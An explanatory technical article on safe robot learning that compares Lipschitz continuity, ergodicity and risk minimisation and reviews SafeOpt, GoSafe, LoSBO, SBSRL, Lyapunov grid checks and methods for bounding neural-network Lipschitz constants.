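# Lipschitz continuity, ergodicity and risk minimisation in safe robot learning

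## What do the three properties say about a learned controller?

Safe robot learning is the study of robots whose controllers are at least partly learned from data, and of what can be guaranteed about their behaviour. A drone learning to fly with an unfamiliar payload will meet situations that nobody tested, and it may damage itself while it learns. To argue that it will still behave acceptably, researchers often appeal to one of three mathematical properties: Lipschitz continuity, ergodicity or risk minimisation.

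Lipschitz continuity limits how fast a function can change between nearby states, so it affects how far a test result applies beyond the case tested. Ergodicity concerns whether the robot can undo a mistake and whether the average over many robots describes any one of them. Risk minimisation concerns how severe the bad outcomes are. None of these guarantees safety by itself, because each yields a bound only under further assumptions. Two of the three terms also have more than one meaning.

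### A delivery robot and its vocabulary

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step, down to a minimum of 0. It can take a 10-step route through a crowd, with a 1 percent chance on each trip that someone destroys it, ending all future deliveries, or a 20-step route that avoids the crowd. The short route has the better average score per trip, but that is a poor reason to choose it, because a robot that keeps taking it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually.

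The robot's state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its position, its speed and whether it still works. An action (control engineers say "input") is what the robot does next, for instance a change of wheel speed or, on a coarser scale, a choice of route. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that tries to give control engineers and machine-learning researchers a common language, write the robot's motion as

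xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where xₖ is the state at step k, uₖ the action, and wₖ the noise, meaning whatever the robot does not control, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian who steps sideways. The function f is the robot's dynamics. Engineers usually know part of it from physics and have to learn the rest from data; the mass of a parcel is a typical unknown.

A policy, or controller, is the rule π that turns what the robot senses into an action, uₖ = π(xₖ). In a learned controller, this rule is often a neural network. Substituting the policy into the equation above gives the closed loop, in which each action affects the next state and therefore the next action. A policy that looks accurate on recorded data can still do badly in the closed loop, because a small error moves the robot to a state slightly different from those in the data, and the next error starts from that state.

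The cost is a number that scores a whole run. Brunke and colleagues calculate it by adding up a cost for each step and a final cost. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, usually reverse the sign and call it reward, as with the delivery robot's points. A constraint is a separate requirement that the robot must meet however good its score is. It takes the form c(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0, so a rule that the robot must stay half a metre from people becomes c = 0.5 − distance, which is positive exactly when the robot is too close. Constraints can also cover actions, such as a limit on motor torque. Brunke and colleagues also count stability as a safety requirement, meaning that the robot should settle on its intended path and not drift or oscillate away from it.

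The mathematics does not determine which constraints to write down, and a proof that a robot keeps its distance does not help if the danger is that it presses too hard. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots that grind, insert, cut or massage, lists limits on contact force and on the energy that a robot puts into its surroundings, and adds human comfort and trust.

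A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and a probability for each possible next state, where those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The route choice is a very small example with two states, "working" and "wrecked". From "working", the short route leads to "wrecked" with probability 0.01 and the long route never does. No action leads out of "wrecked", so it is an absorbing state.

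### Lipschitz continuity

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For a function h and any two inputs a and b in the region of interest,

‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖

where the double bars measure the size of a difference. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the policy sets the robot's speed, in metres per second, from its distance in metres to the nearest person, and suppose L = 2. A sensor error of 10 centimetres can then change the commanded speed by at most 20 centimetres per second. An engineer who has tested the robot at a distance of 3 metres therefore knows something about its speed at 2.9 metres, without running that test.

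A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the region over which it is measured, so interpreting the constant requires knowing the region. The function that squares its input has a Lipschitz constant of 2 between 0 and 1 and 20 between 0 and 10. It has no Lipschitz constant over all numbers because it keeps getting steeper. A function that jumps has no finite constant on any region that includes the jump, however flat it is on either side.

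It also matters which function the Lipschitz inequality describes. Brunke and colleagues cover methods that assume it of the robot's dynamics and methods that impose it on the policy. Designers can make the policy smooth because they build the network, but they can't choose the dynamics. A policy that changes its commands gradually can still drive the robot off a kerb.

### Ergodicity, in two senses

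The older use of the word in safe robot learning is about getting back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put it informally: an environment is ergodic if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Formally, for every pair of states s and s′ there must be some policy π_r such that

Pr(the robot reaches s′ at some time, starting from s and following π_r) = 1

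where the probability covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about its own dynamics. A helicopter that is learning to fly fails this test, since after a crash it cannot recover on its own. So does the delivery robot, because of the wreck.

Most robots don't need to be able to get from every state to every other state. Moldovan and Abbeel require only that the robot can get home. They call a policy δ-safe if, when the operator recalls the robot, some return policy brings it back to its home state with probability at least δ, where the user chooses δ. This weaker requirement, which can be called returnability, depends on the robot's policy as well as its environment. The delivery robot that always takes the long route meets it, even though the wrecked state still exists.

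Definitions of ergodicity differ in substance across the literature. Moldovan and Abbeel require that a suitable return policy exist. Brunke and colleagues define ergodicity for a given policy, under which any state must be reachable from any other. Baumann and colleagues quote a stricter textbook definition, which requires that the robot end up circulating in the same group of states under every fixed policy. A robot that can park in either of two places meets Moldovan and Abbeel's definition but fails the textbook one, because "stay where you are" is a policy and can leave the robot in either place.

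The other sense is about averages. Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if, for every step k and every robot i,

lim (N→∞) (1/N) Σⱼ rₖ(j) = lim (T→∞) (1/T) Σₜ rₜ(i)

with probability 1, where rₖ(j) is the reward that robot j receives at step k. On the left is the average over an endless fleet at a single moment, and on the right the average of one robot over an endless working life. Reward ergodicity means that the two agree. It matters because the usual aim in reinforcement learning is to maximise expected reward, which is an average of the fleet kind, while the owner of a single robot lives with the other one. Taken literally the definition is demanding, since it rules out any warm-up period, so Baumann and colleagues also define a weaker version in which the averages need to agree only once the process has settled.

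People easily confuse the two senses of ergodicity because one implies the other in a standard case, as Baumann and colleagues prove. They assume a fixed policy, finitely many states, transition probabilities that do not change, and rewards that depend only on the latest transition. If the robot can then get from any state to any other and is not locked into a fixed cycle, its rewards are ergodic in the weaker version. They are ergodic in the strict version if the robot's starting state is also drawn from its stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time it spends in each state.

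The implication does not run backwards, however. If a robot received the same reward whether wrecked or working, its rewards would be ergodic and the wreck would be just as permanent. Nor is it enough that a way back exists. Imagine a fleet divided between a small town and a big city where deliveries earn different amounts, with a road between the two and a policy that never uses it. Every robot could drive to the other place, so no position is irrecoverable, yet the fleet's average matches the earnings of no robot in it. A paper that assumes "ergodicity" may be assuming either thing, and a reader has to check which. (Planners for search robots use the word in yet another way, for "ergodic" coverage, where a robot spends time in each area in proportion to the chance of finding something there.)

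### Risk minimisation, in two senses

In control and finance, to minimise risk is to choose the policy whose bad outcomes are least bad. The cost J of a run varies from run to run, and a risk measure is a rule that turns this whole distribution of costs into one number:

choose π to minimise Risk(J)

If the measure is the plain average, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Other measures give more weight to runs with high costs. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. With α set to 0.01, CVaR for the delivery robot's short route covers only the one trip in a hundred on which someone destroys the robot, and leaves out the 99 successful trips. Some robotics papers use "risk" more narrowly. Brunke and colleagues describe navigation methods in which it means the probability of a collision, which a set of neural networks predicts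 from the robot's current state and planned actions.

In statistics and machine learning, risk is simply expected loss. A loss ℓ scores one case, for example the squared gap between the stopping distance that a model predicted and the one that occurred. Since nobody knows the true expectation, the learner minimises the average over n recorded cases z₁ to zₙ:

choose π to minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(π, zᵢ)

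This is empirical risk minimisation, and most neural networks are trained by some version of it. It is nearly the opposite of the other sense, which was devised to avoid relying on the average, because it minimises an average over only the recorded cases. If the recorded trips include no wreck, wrecks contribute nothing to the estimate. A statement that a controller "minimises risk" can therefore mean that its designers took special care over disasters, or only that it fitted its training data well.

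### How strong is the safety claim?

Brunke and colleagues sort safety claims into three levels, which are easiest to follow with the half-metre rule.

At Level I, the method encourages the robot to respect the constraint. It may add a penalty to the objective whenever the robot comes too close, or require the expected total of violations over a run to stay below a threshold. Neither rules out a collision on a given run.

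At Level II the constraint holds with at least a stated probability, Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p. Brunke and colleagues apply this probability to each time step, so the guarantee is weaker over a whole trip. With p = 0.99, a trip of 10 steps is guaranteed only about a 90 percent chance of having no violations.

At Level III, the constraint holds at every step for every disturbance the model allows. Many robots mix levels, with hard limits on the motors and softer ones on position.

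Of the three properties, Lipschitz continuity supports the strongest claims about a learned controller. Brunke and colleagues place at Level III a group of methods that calculate how large the policy's Lipschitz constant can be before the closed loop might become unstable, then train the network to stay below that limit. These methods certify stability, which doesn't guarantee that the robot will never touch a pedestrian, and they often need dynamics of a particular form. Another method reaches Level II. It assumes known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and learns the unknown part with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It also needs an initial safe policy and a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose decrease at every step shows that the robot is returning to its target.

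Ergodicity is harder to place. The review discusses Moldovan and Abbeel's work among the methods that only encourage safety. But a guarantee of getting home with probability at least δ has the form of a Level II claim, which seems the better description if the robot's beliefs about its dynamics are sound. Reward ergodicity belongs to no level, since it does not constrain the robot. It is a condition for trusting averages, so it matters for Level I methods that limit expected violations, because a fleet can meet such a limit on average while one robot in it does far worse.

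Risk-averse reinforcement learning is at Level I in the review. It tries to make the worst outcomes as mild as possible, but does not guarantee how mild they will be. Empirical risk minimisation alone does not reach even Level I, because it need not include any constraint.

The higher levels draw on prior knowledge, and a simulated test by Brunke and colleagues gives some idea of how this works. They gave a small quadrotor's controller a model with 1.5 times the craft's real mass. Without learning, the controller underestimated the effect of full thrust, and the quadrotor soon broke its position limit. With a Gaussian process fitted to 80 seconds of flight data, the controller kept a margin from the limit in proportion to its 95 percent confidence interval, and the quadrotor stayed inside. They also trained reinforcement learning methods to balance a pole on a cart, using more than nine hours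 of simulated data for each method. Adding a safety layer substantially reduced violations during learning but gave no such margin. The two tasks are too different for a fair comparison, and Brunke and colleagues do not present the results as one.

The guarantee at a higher safety level also depends on its assumptions. Brunke and colleagues note that two of these, a known Lipschitz constant for the true dynamics and a known bound on the disturbances, are difficult to verify before the robot operates. If an engineer guesses too low a Lipschitz constant, the Level III proof is still mathematically valid, but it does not apply to the real robot.

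## How does a Lipschitz constant extend a safety test to untested cases?

Suppose an engineer is tuning a drone's controller, which has one adjustable setting, and the drone must stay at least 1 metre above the ground. The engineer flies it once with the setting at 1.0 and records a lowest height of 1.6 metres. That setting has a safety margin of 0.6, the lowest height minus 1. (The margin is a constraint c with its sign reversed, taken at the worst moment of the run, so a positive margin is safe.) If L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin, moving the setting by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. A setting at distance d from a tested one with margin m therefore has a margin of at least

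m − L d

which cannot be negative as long as d is no more than m/L. With m = 0.6 and L = 2, one flight certifies every setting within 0.3 of the tested one, here from 0.7 to 1.3.

This works only if L is right. If the true constant is 4, the flight certifies only the settings within 0.15. A setting 0.3 away could have a margin as low as 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6, which would put the drone 0.4 metres above the ground. The first flight can't reveal this risk, because its result would be the same whether the constant were 2 or 4.

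One test certifies only a small neighbourhood, but the engineer can run another test at its edge to extend it. If a flight at 1.3 shows a margin of 0.4, the settings up to 1.5 are certified too. The engineer therefore only has to test settings already certified as safe. Because measurements are noisy, the engineer needs a lower bound on the margin instead of the measured value. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain this bound.

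### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, automates this search. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best input to an unknown function in few trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. In the original version, a single function f measures both performance and safety. Setting x has performance f(x) and counts as safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. Later versions use separate functions for the safety constraints.

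The user supplies a finite list of candidate settings, a Lipschitz constant L for f, and a non-empty initial safe set. The settings in this initial set can perform very badly. For a robot arm that has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) suggests starting the search from a controller that barely moves the arm, which is safe but fails at the task.

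In each round, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to all the results so far. For every setting x, the process gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which SafeOpt turns into an interval from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x). Much of the later criticism of SafeOpt concerns how people choose β, the uncertainty factor. SafeOpt keeps only the part of the interval that lies within all the earlier intervals for x, so the lower bound ℓ(x) never falls and the upper bound u(x) never rises.

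SafeOpt then enlarges the safe set. It adds a setting x′ if some setting x that is already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two. This is the drone calculation again, with ℓ(x) − h in place of the measured margin.

Next, SafeOpt chooses which safe setting to try. The candidates include maximisers, which might be the best setting because their upper bound u(x) is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. They also include expanders, which might enlarge the safe set. A setting is an expander if a true value as high as u(x) would let SafeOpt certify new settings. In the drone example, with h = 0 and a safe set that ends at 1.3, a setting of 1.25 with an upper bound of 0.5 is an expander, since a value of 0.5 would certify everything up to 1.5. SafeOpt picks the maximiser or expander with the widest interval, runs it on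 the robot, adds the result to its data and starts the next round.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theorem behind SafeOpt. If the user sets the parameters correctly, SafeOpt avoids unsafe settings and converges to the best setting it can safely reach, with a probability 1 − δ that the user chooses in advance. This probability covers the whole search, not just a single trial.

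Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune robot controllers, including a well-known case on a quadrotor, as well as a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out that the policies from this tuning are specific to one task, and that someone must reset the robot between trials. According to Fiedler and colleagues, the variant that became most popular in robotics leaves out the Lipschitz constant. It treats a setting as safe whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound is above the threshold, so its safety depends entirely on β.

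Computation also limits the use of Gaussian processes on mobile robots with small onboard computers, because the time required grows with the cube of the number of data points. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues instead estimate the value at a setting by taking a weighted average of the results within a distance λ of it. The true values at those nearby settings differ from the one being estimated by at most Lλ, so the error is at most Lλ plus a term for noise. Their algorithm, CoLSafe, therefore uses the Lipschitz constant L twice, once to bound the estimate and once to enlarge the safe set, so an error in L affects both steps. In a simulation of a seven-jointed Franka robot arm, CoLSafe and SafeOpt explored a similar range of controller settings after 410 trials each, but CoLSafe needed much less computation.

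### GoSafe and separate safe regions

SafeOpt may miss the best safe setting. If an unsafe region lies between two safe regions, SafeOpt stays in the one where it started. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) note in *GoSafe* that separate safe regions occur even in linear systems with adjustable parameters.

GoSafe gets across the gap by using the time that a bad controller setting usually takes to cause damage, which SafeOpt ignores. During that time, a monitor can watch the robot's state and switch to a different controller. GoSafe therefore records pairs of settings and starting states. A pair is safe if the robot, started in that state with that setting, never breaks a constraint.

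GoSafe searches in three stages. It first runs SafeOpt from one fixed starting state. When that yields nothing new, it also varies the starting state and learns which settings can keep the robot safe from which states. Finally, it tries settings from outside the safe set, always starting the robot in a safe state. If the robot reaches the border of the states for which GoSafe has found a safe backup policy, GoSafe switches to the policy for that state. A run that ends without a switch reveals a new safe region, which GoSafe explores by returning to the earlier stages. GoSafe has to vary the starting state before searching outside the safe set because otherwise it would have identified very few recoverable states and would have to interrupt many experiments.

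GoSafe needs two Lipschitz constants, L_a for changes in the setting a and L_x for changes in the starting state x₀. It certifies a new pair (a′, x₀′) from a safe pair (a, x₀) if, for each constraint,

ℓ(a, x₀) − L_a ‖a − a′‖ − L_x (‖x₀ − x₀′‖ + μ) ≥ 0

Here μ is a distance, not the Gaussian process's prediction. GoSafe stores states on a grid, and part of the margin has to cover the gap of up to μ between a real state and the nearest grid point. Under further conditions on the robot's dynamics, the GoSafe paper proves that the method converges to the best safe setting anywhere, again with a high probability of avoiding failures. It also reports hardware experiments on a Furuta pendulum, which swings from a motor-driven horizontal arm.

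### A Lyapunov check on a grid

SafeOpt treats each run of the robot as one trial with one result. Berkenkamp and colleagues apply Lipschitz constants within a run, to the robot's individual states, to find a region of attraction. If the closed-loop system starts in this set of states, it stays there and eventually reaches its target.

Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If v decreases at every step from every state where v(x) ≤ c, then those states form a region of attraction. They cannot check infinitely many states individually, so they check the decrease on a grid and use Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. Every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate.

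The argument starts from a state x and its nearest grid point, and follows the difference between them through one step of the closed loop. The values of v at the two points differ by at most L_v τ, where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. The policy has constant L_π, so the two actions differ by at most L_π τ, and state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The dynamics have constant L_f, so the next states differ by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ. Applying v to these next states multiplies the difference by L_v again. The change in v over one step therefore differs between x and the grid point by at most L_dv τ, where

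L_dv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

If v falls by more than L_dv τ at every grid point in the region, it also falls at every state between them. Since the dynamics are partly unknown, Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Gaussian process to bound the next value of v from above, so the conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

With L_v = 1, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 2, the combined constant is 1 × 1.2 × 3 + 1 = 4.6. On a grid with τ = 0.01, v has to fall by more than 0.046 at every grid point. A policy with L_π = 0.5 would lower this threshold to 0.028, which is one reason to limit a network's Lipschitz constant. Near the target, the check fails under any policy, because v cannot be negative and so cannot fall by 0.046 from a value below 0.046. The method instead assumes that the initial policy already stabilises the robot in some small region around the target.

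The number of grid points is a much bigger problem. Suppose each coordinate of the state runs from −1 to 1. With two coordinates, neighbouring grid points can be 0.01 apart, which makes 200 points per coordinate and 40,000 in total. A drone's state has about twelve coordinates: its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change. The differences in all twelve now have to add up to no more than 0.01, so each coordinate needs 1,200 points and the grid has about 9 × 10³⁶. A coarser grid with τ = 0.1 still has about 9 × 10²⁴ points, and v has to fall by 0.46 at each of them. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that the check does not have to run in real time, and that larger systems would need a grid that is fine only where necessary.

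Their experiment therefore uses a system with only two coordinates, the angle and angular speed of a simulated inverted pendulum. The motor is too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle. The controller starts with a model that underestimates the mass and omits friction, and the best policy for that model keeps the pendulum upright only within a small region. The algorithm then alternates between improving a neural network policy, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and collecting data at the most informative points from which the pendulum will stay inside the current region. After 50 data points, the certified region was considerably larger and still lay inside the true one, control performance had improved drastically, and the pendulum had never fallen.

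In the pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the uncertainty factor at 2 instead of using the proven one, because they found the theoretical intervals too cautious for efficient learning. They say this gives a high-probability statement about each state separately, but no longer about all states together. A region of attraction requires the decrease at all of its states, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover this experiment, which only illustrates the method.

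### The guessed uncertainty factor

Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proven factor with a guess. Published values include 2, 3 and 4, and GoSafe used 3. SafeOpt's theorem needs the intervals to hold for every setting and in every round at once, whereas a factor of 2 covers a single normally distributed quantity about 95 percent of the time.

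A valid factor is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

where R describes the size of the noise, λ is now the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, I is the identity matrix, and K is a matrix of similarities between the tested settings. A function called the kernel supplies these similarities, and it encodes how smooth the user expects f to be. B is an upper bound on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel can build. Roughly speaking, this norm is large if f is large or wiggly by the kernel's standards. Since the second term is never negative, a function with a norm of 10 needs a factor above 10, at least five times the usual guess.

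Fiedler and colleagues tested this guess by generating 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drawing 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and fitting a Gaussian process to every data set with the factor set to 2. On average, the function left the interval at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function.

An interval that fails somewhere does not always lead to an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. On the worst of the 100 functions they tried, 2,862 of 10,000 runs broke the safety constraint. The average over all 100 was 3.95 percent, which is still far too high for an algorithm meant to avoid any violation. An engineer with a new robot cannot know whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

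With the proven formula and the correct norm, the violations disappeared. But nobody knows the norm of a real robot's performance function. Fiedler and colleagues found no known mathematical description of the RKHS norm that would let an engineer derive an upper bound from ordinary knowledge about the robot. When they set the norm to 2.5 instead of 10, violations returned in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. Setting it to 20 produced no violations, but more than two thirds of the runs never started because the intervals were too wide to certify anything new.

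| Method | Runs with a violation (average) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, factor fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
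| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance in these results of Fiedler and colleagues is 0 percent at the safety threshold and 100 percent at the function's true maximum. The kernel can cause trouble too. When the Gaussian process expected the function to vary four times more slowly than it did, violations came back even with the correct norm. (The paper gives a rate of 12.57 percent over all runs and 9.43 percent for the worst function. These cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the worst case.)

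### LoSBO

The last row of the table is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. LoSBO keeps SafeOpt's way of choosing trials but does not let the Gaussian process decide what is safe. It needs only a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the measurement error never exceeds. After measuring a value y at setting x, it adds every setting x′ for which

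y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h

The proof is that the true value at x is at least y − E and the value at x′ is at most L d(x, x′) lower, so the value at x′ is at least h. If the drone's height reading can be wrong by 0.05 metres, the safe radius around the first flight shrinks from 0.3 to (0.6 − 0.05)/2 = 0.275.

If L and E are valid, every trial is certain to be safe, which is Level III in the classification by Brunke and colleagues. The uncertainty factor now affects only how well the search explores, so the user can adjust it freely, even during a run. Fiedler and colleagues left it at 2, the value that made SafeOpt unsafe. LoSBO still had no violations, and its final performance was the best in the table.

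SafeOpt's proof that it finds the best reachable setting doesn't carry over to LoSBO, because the proof depends on the Gaussian process helping to determine the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some unusual functions, although they did not come across one. LoSBO also requires a noise bound E, and no valid E exists for a sensor with normally distributed errors, because such errors can be arbitrarily large. Even with a correct E, a barely safe setting can produce a reading below the threshold and set off an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues doubled E in their experiments, which prevents these false alarms but makes the safe set smaller.

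The comparison also favoured LoSBO because Fiedler and colleagues set L for each test function by computing the steepest slope from the function itself and adding 10 percent. An engineer with a real robot cannot do this. SafeOpt received the same constant, so the experiment fairly tests the effect of a wrong uncertainty factor or norm, but it does not test the effect of a wrong L. LoSBO has no other safeguard against that error, and if L is half the true value, every safe radius is twice as large as it should be.

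The case for LoSBO is therefore that engineers can reason about a Lipschitz constant more easily than about an RKHS norm. This seems right, since a limit on how much performance changes per unit of a setting has a physical meaning. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a later summary for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest that the constant could come from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge each case.

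Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a finite list of candidate settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters to tune. Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, that avoids the list. Every test certifies a ball of settings around the tested one, with radius (y − E − h)/L, so the safe set is a collection of overlapping balls. LoS-GP-UCB searches inside each ball with standard numerical optimisation and keeps LoSBO's safety guarantee. This makes it easier to tune more controller parameters, but the Lyapunov grid still needs points that cover every state in the region.

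### What a 2026 successor still assumes

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm that learns a model of the robot's dynamics and improves its policy from one run to the next. Its safety theorem still assumes a known bound B on the RKHS norm of the model's error, an assumption that Fiedler and colleagues consider impossible to verify in practice at present. The theorem also assumes normally distributed noise and at least one policy that is safe under every dynamics the prior knowledge allows.

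SBSRL does not use a Lipschitz constant to decide what is safe. It draws M random versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if the policy meets a slightly tightened constraint in all of them. If M is large enough, at least one version is probably close to the real robot, and a policy that is safe in all versions is then safe in reality. The required number is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

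where n is the number of state coordinates and φ is a positive number that grows as the user demands a closer match. For two coordinates, B = 3 and δ = 0.01, the formula asks for more than 37,000 versions even if φ is ignored. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and find that far fewer are enough in practice. Using fewer, however, means giving up the proof for the sake of a workable algorithm, much as SafeOpt's users did with the uncertainty factor.

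SafeOpt limits the probability that any trial breaks the constraint, whereas SBSRL guarantees with high probability that the expected total cost of every run during learning stays below a limit (a Level I requirement). Like SafeOpt, SBSRL guarantees near-optimal performance only among the policies it can reach from its starting point through a continuous series of safe ones.

Vignola and colleagues also tested SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. The controller acted 60 times per second on 45 measurements, far too many for a grid to cover. They trained it on recorded drives, then let it keep learning on the car. Over three repetitions it improved on its starting policy and stayed within the safety limit, while a version that checked only the average prediction collided harder or more often. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because it applies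 to Gaussian processes and the car's model was an ensemble of neural networks.

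## How can a neural network be kept from reacting too sharply?

A low Lipschitz constant L_π for the policy makes the Lyapunov check on a grid easier to pass and also limits the effect of sensor errors. If the errors have size at most ζ, the action changes by at most L_π ζ. For example, if a robot has 25 sensor readings and each may be wrong by up to 0.01, the combined size of the errors is at most √25 × 0.01 = 0.05. They can then change the action by up to 0.6 if L_π is 12, but only by 0.1 if L_π is 2. These limits hold for every error of that size, including one that an attacker designs to do as much damage as possible.

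Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's Lipschitz constant small, so engineers have to find a bound on it and enforce that bound during training.

### The product of the layers

A simple network alternates between linear layers and activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a fixed vector. An activation function then changes each resulting number separately. For example, the common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

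To bound the constant, take two inputs and follow the difference between them through the network. The fixed vector cancels out, so a linear layer simply multiplies the difference by W. The most that W can stretch any vector is its largest singular value, written ‖W‖. ReLU and the other usual activation functions never enlarge a difference. Each layer therefore multiplies the difference by at most ‖W‖, and for a network with K layers

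L_π ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

Three layers with largest singular values of 3, 2 and 2 give a bound of 12.

The true Lipschitz constant can be far lower than the product of the layers' constants, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 2. The product bound is 3 × 2 = 6. Together, though, the layers multiply the first coordinate by 0.3 and the second by 0.2, so their true constant is 0.3. Activation functions widen the gap, since a ReLU that outputs zero for both inputs passes on no difference between them.

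Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. A computer can search for two nearby inputs whose outputs differ as much as possible, but the ratio of the output difference to the input difference is only a lower bound on the constant. A guarantee has to use an upper bound, such as the product of the layers' constants.

A change that lowers the bound can make the network react more sharply. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) prove that pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, never raises a certain product bound. Their bound uses cruder measures of a matrix's size than the largest singular value, and they acknowledge that it can be loose. For example, a single layer whose matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a true constant of 1.41. Changing the −1 to 0 lowers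 their bound from 2 to 1.73 but raises the true constant to 1.62.

### Ways to limit the constant

Spectral normalisation enforces the product bound directly. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so every layer has a constant of 1 and the whole network has a constant of at most 1. Multiplying the output by a chosen number γ then allows a constant of up to γ. The method takes little compute, because a few matrix multiplications are enough to estimate the singular value. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so a strict certificate needs an accurate calculation at the end. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to walking robots. The method's weakness is that the product bound is loose, so a network allowed a constant of 10 often ends up with a much smaller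 one and may then be too smooth to do its task.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, reduces this slack by analysing all the layers together. If two inputs to a ReLU differ by p, its outputs differ by some q between 0 and p, so q(p − q) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives the inequality for each neuron i a non-negative weight λᵢ and looks for the smallest L such that

‖Δy‖² − L²‖Δx‖² + Σᵢ 2λᵢ qᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0

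for all possible differences, where Δx is the difference in the network's input and Δy the difference in its output. The sum can never be negative in a real network, so the rest of the expression cannot be positive. That means ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖, which makes L a valid bound. Finding the weights and L is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its true optimum.

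LipSDP's computing time grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons multiplies it by eight. LipSDP is also harder to apply during training than to a finished network, because the problem loses its convenient form once the weights can vary too. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) rewrites the condition so that training can include it. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the resulting network had a certified constant of 9.8 and classified 97.1 percent correctly, compared with 140.6 and 96.5 percent for ordinary training.

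For larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues offer a faster variant that checks each layer only in a few random directions. Its bound holds with high probability rather than certainty. The bound is again a product over the layers, so a low value comes from training that has shrunk the layers, not from a sharper analysis. On ResNet18, a network that classifies photographs, the variant needed 5.4 gigabytes of memory, against 116.8 for a competing semidefinite method. But the certified constant was about 65,000. At that value, a sensor error of 0.0001 could change a robot's action by 6.5.

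A third approach builds layers that satisfy the bound whatever values training gives their parameters. The Cayley layer, for instance, starts from an unrestricted square matrix P, forms A = P − Pᵀ, and uses the weights

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

This W is always orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector and all its singular values are 1. The Sandwich layer places the activation function between two matrices and restricts them jointly. The whole layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, although the individual linear steps can stretch a vector by a factor of more than 1.

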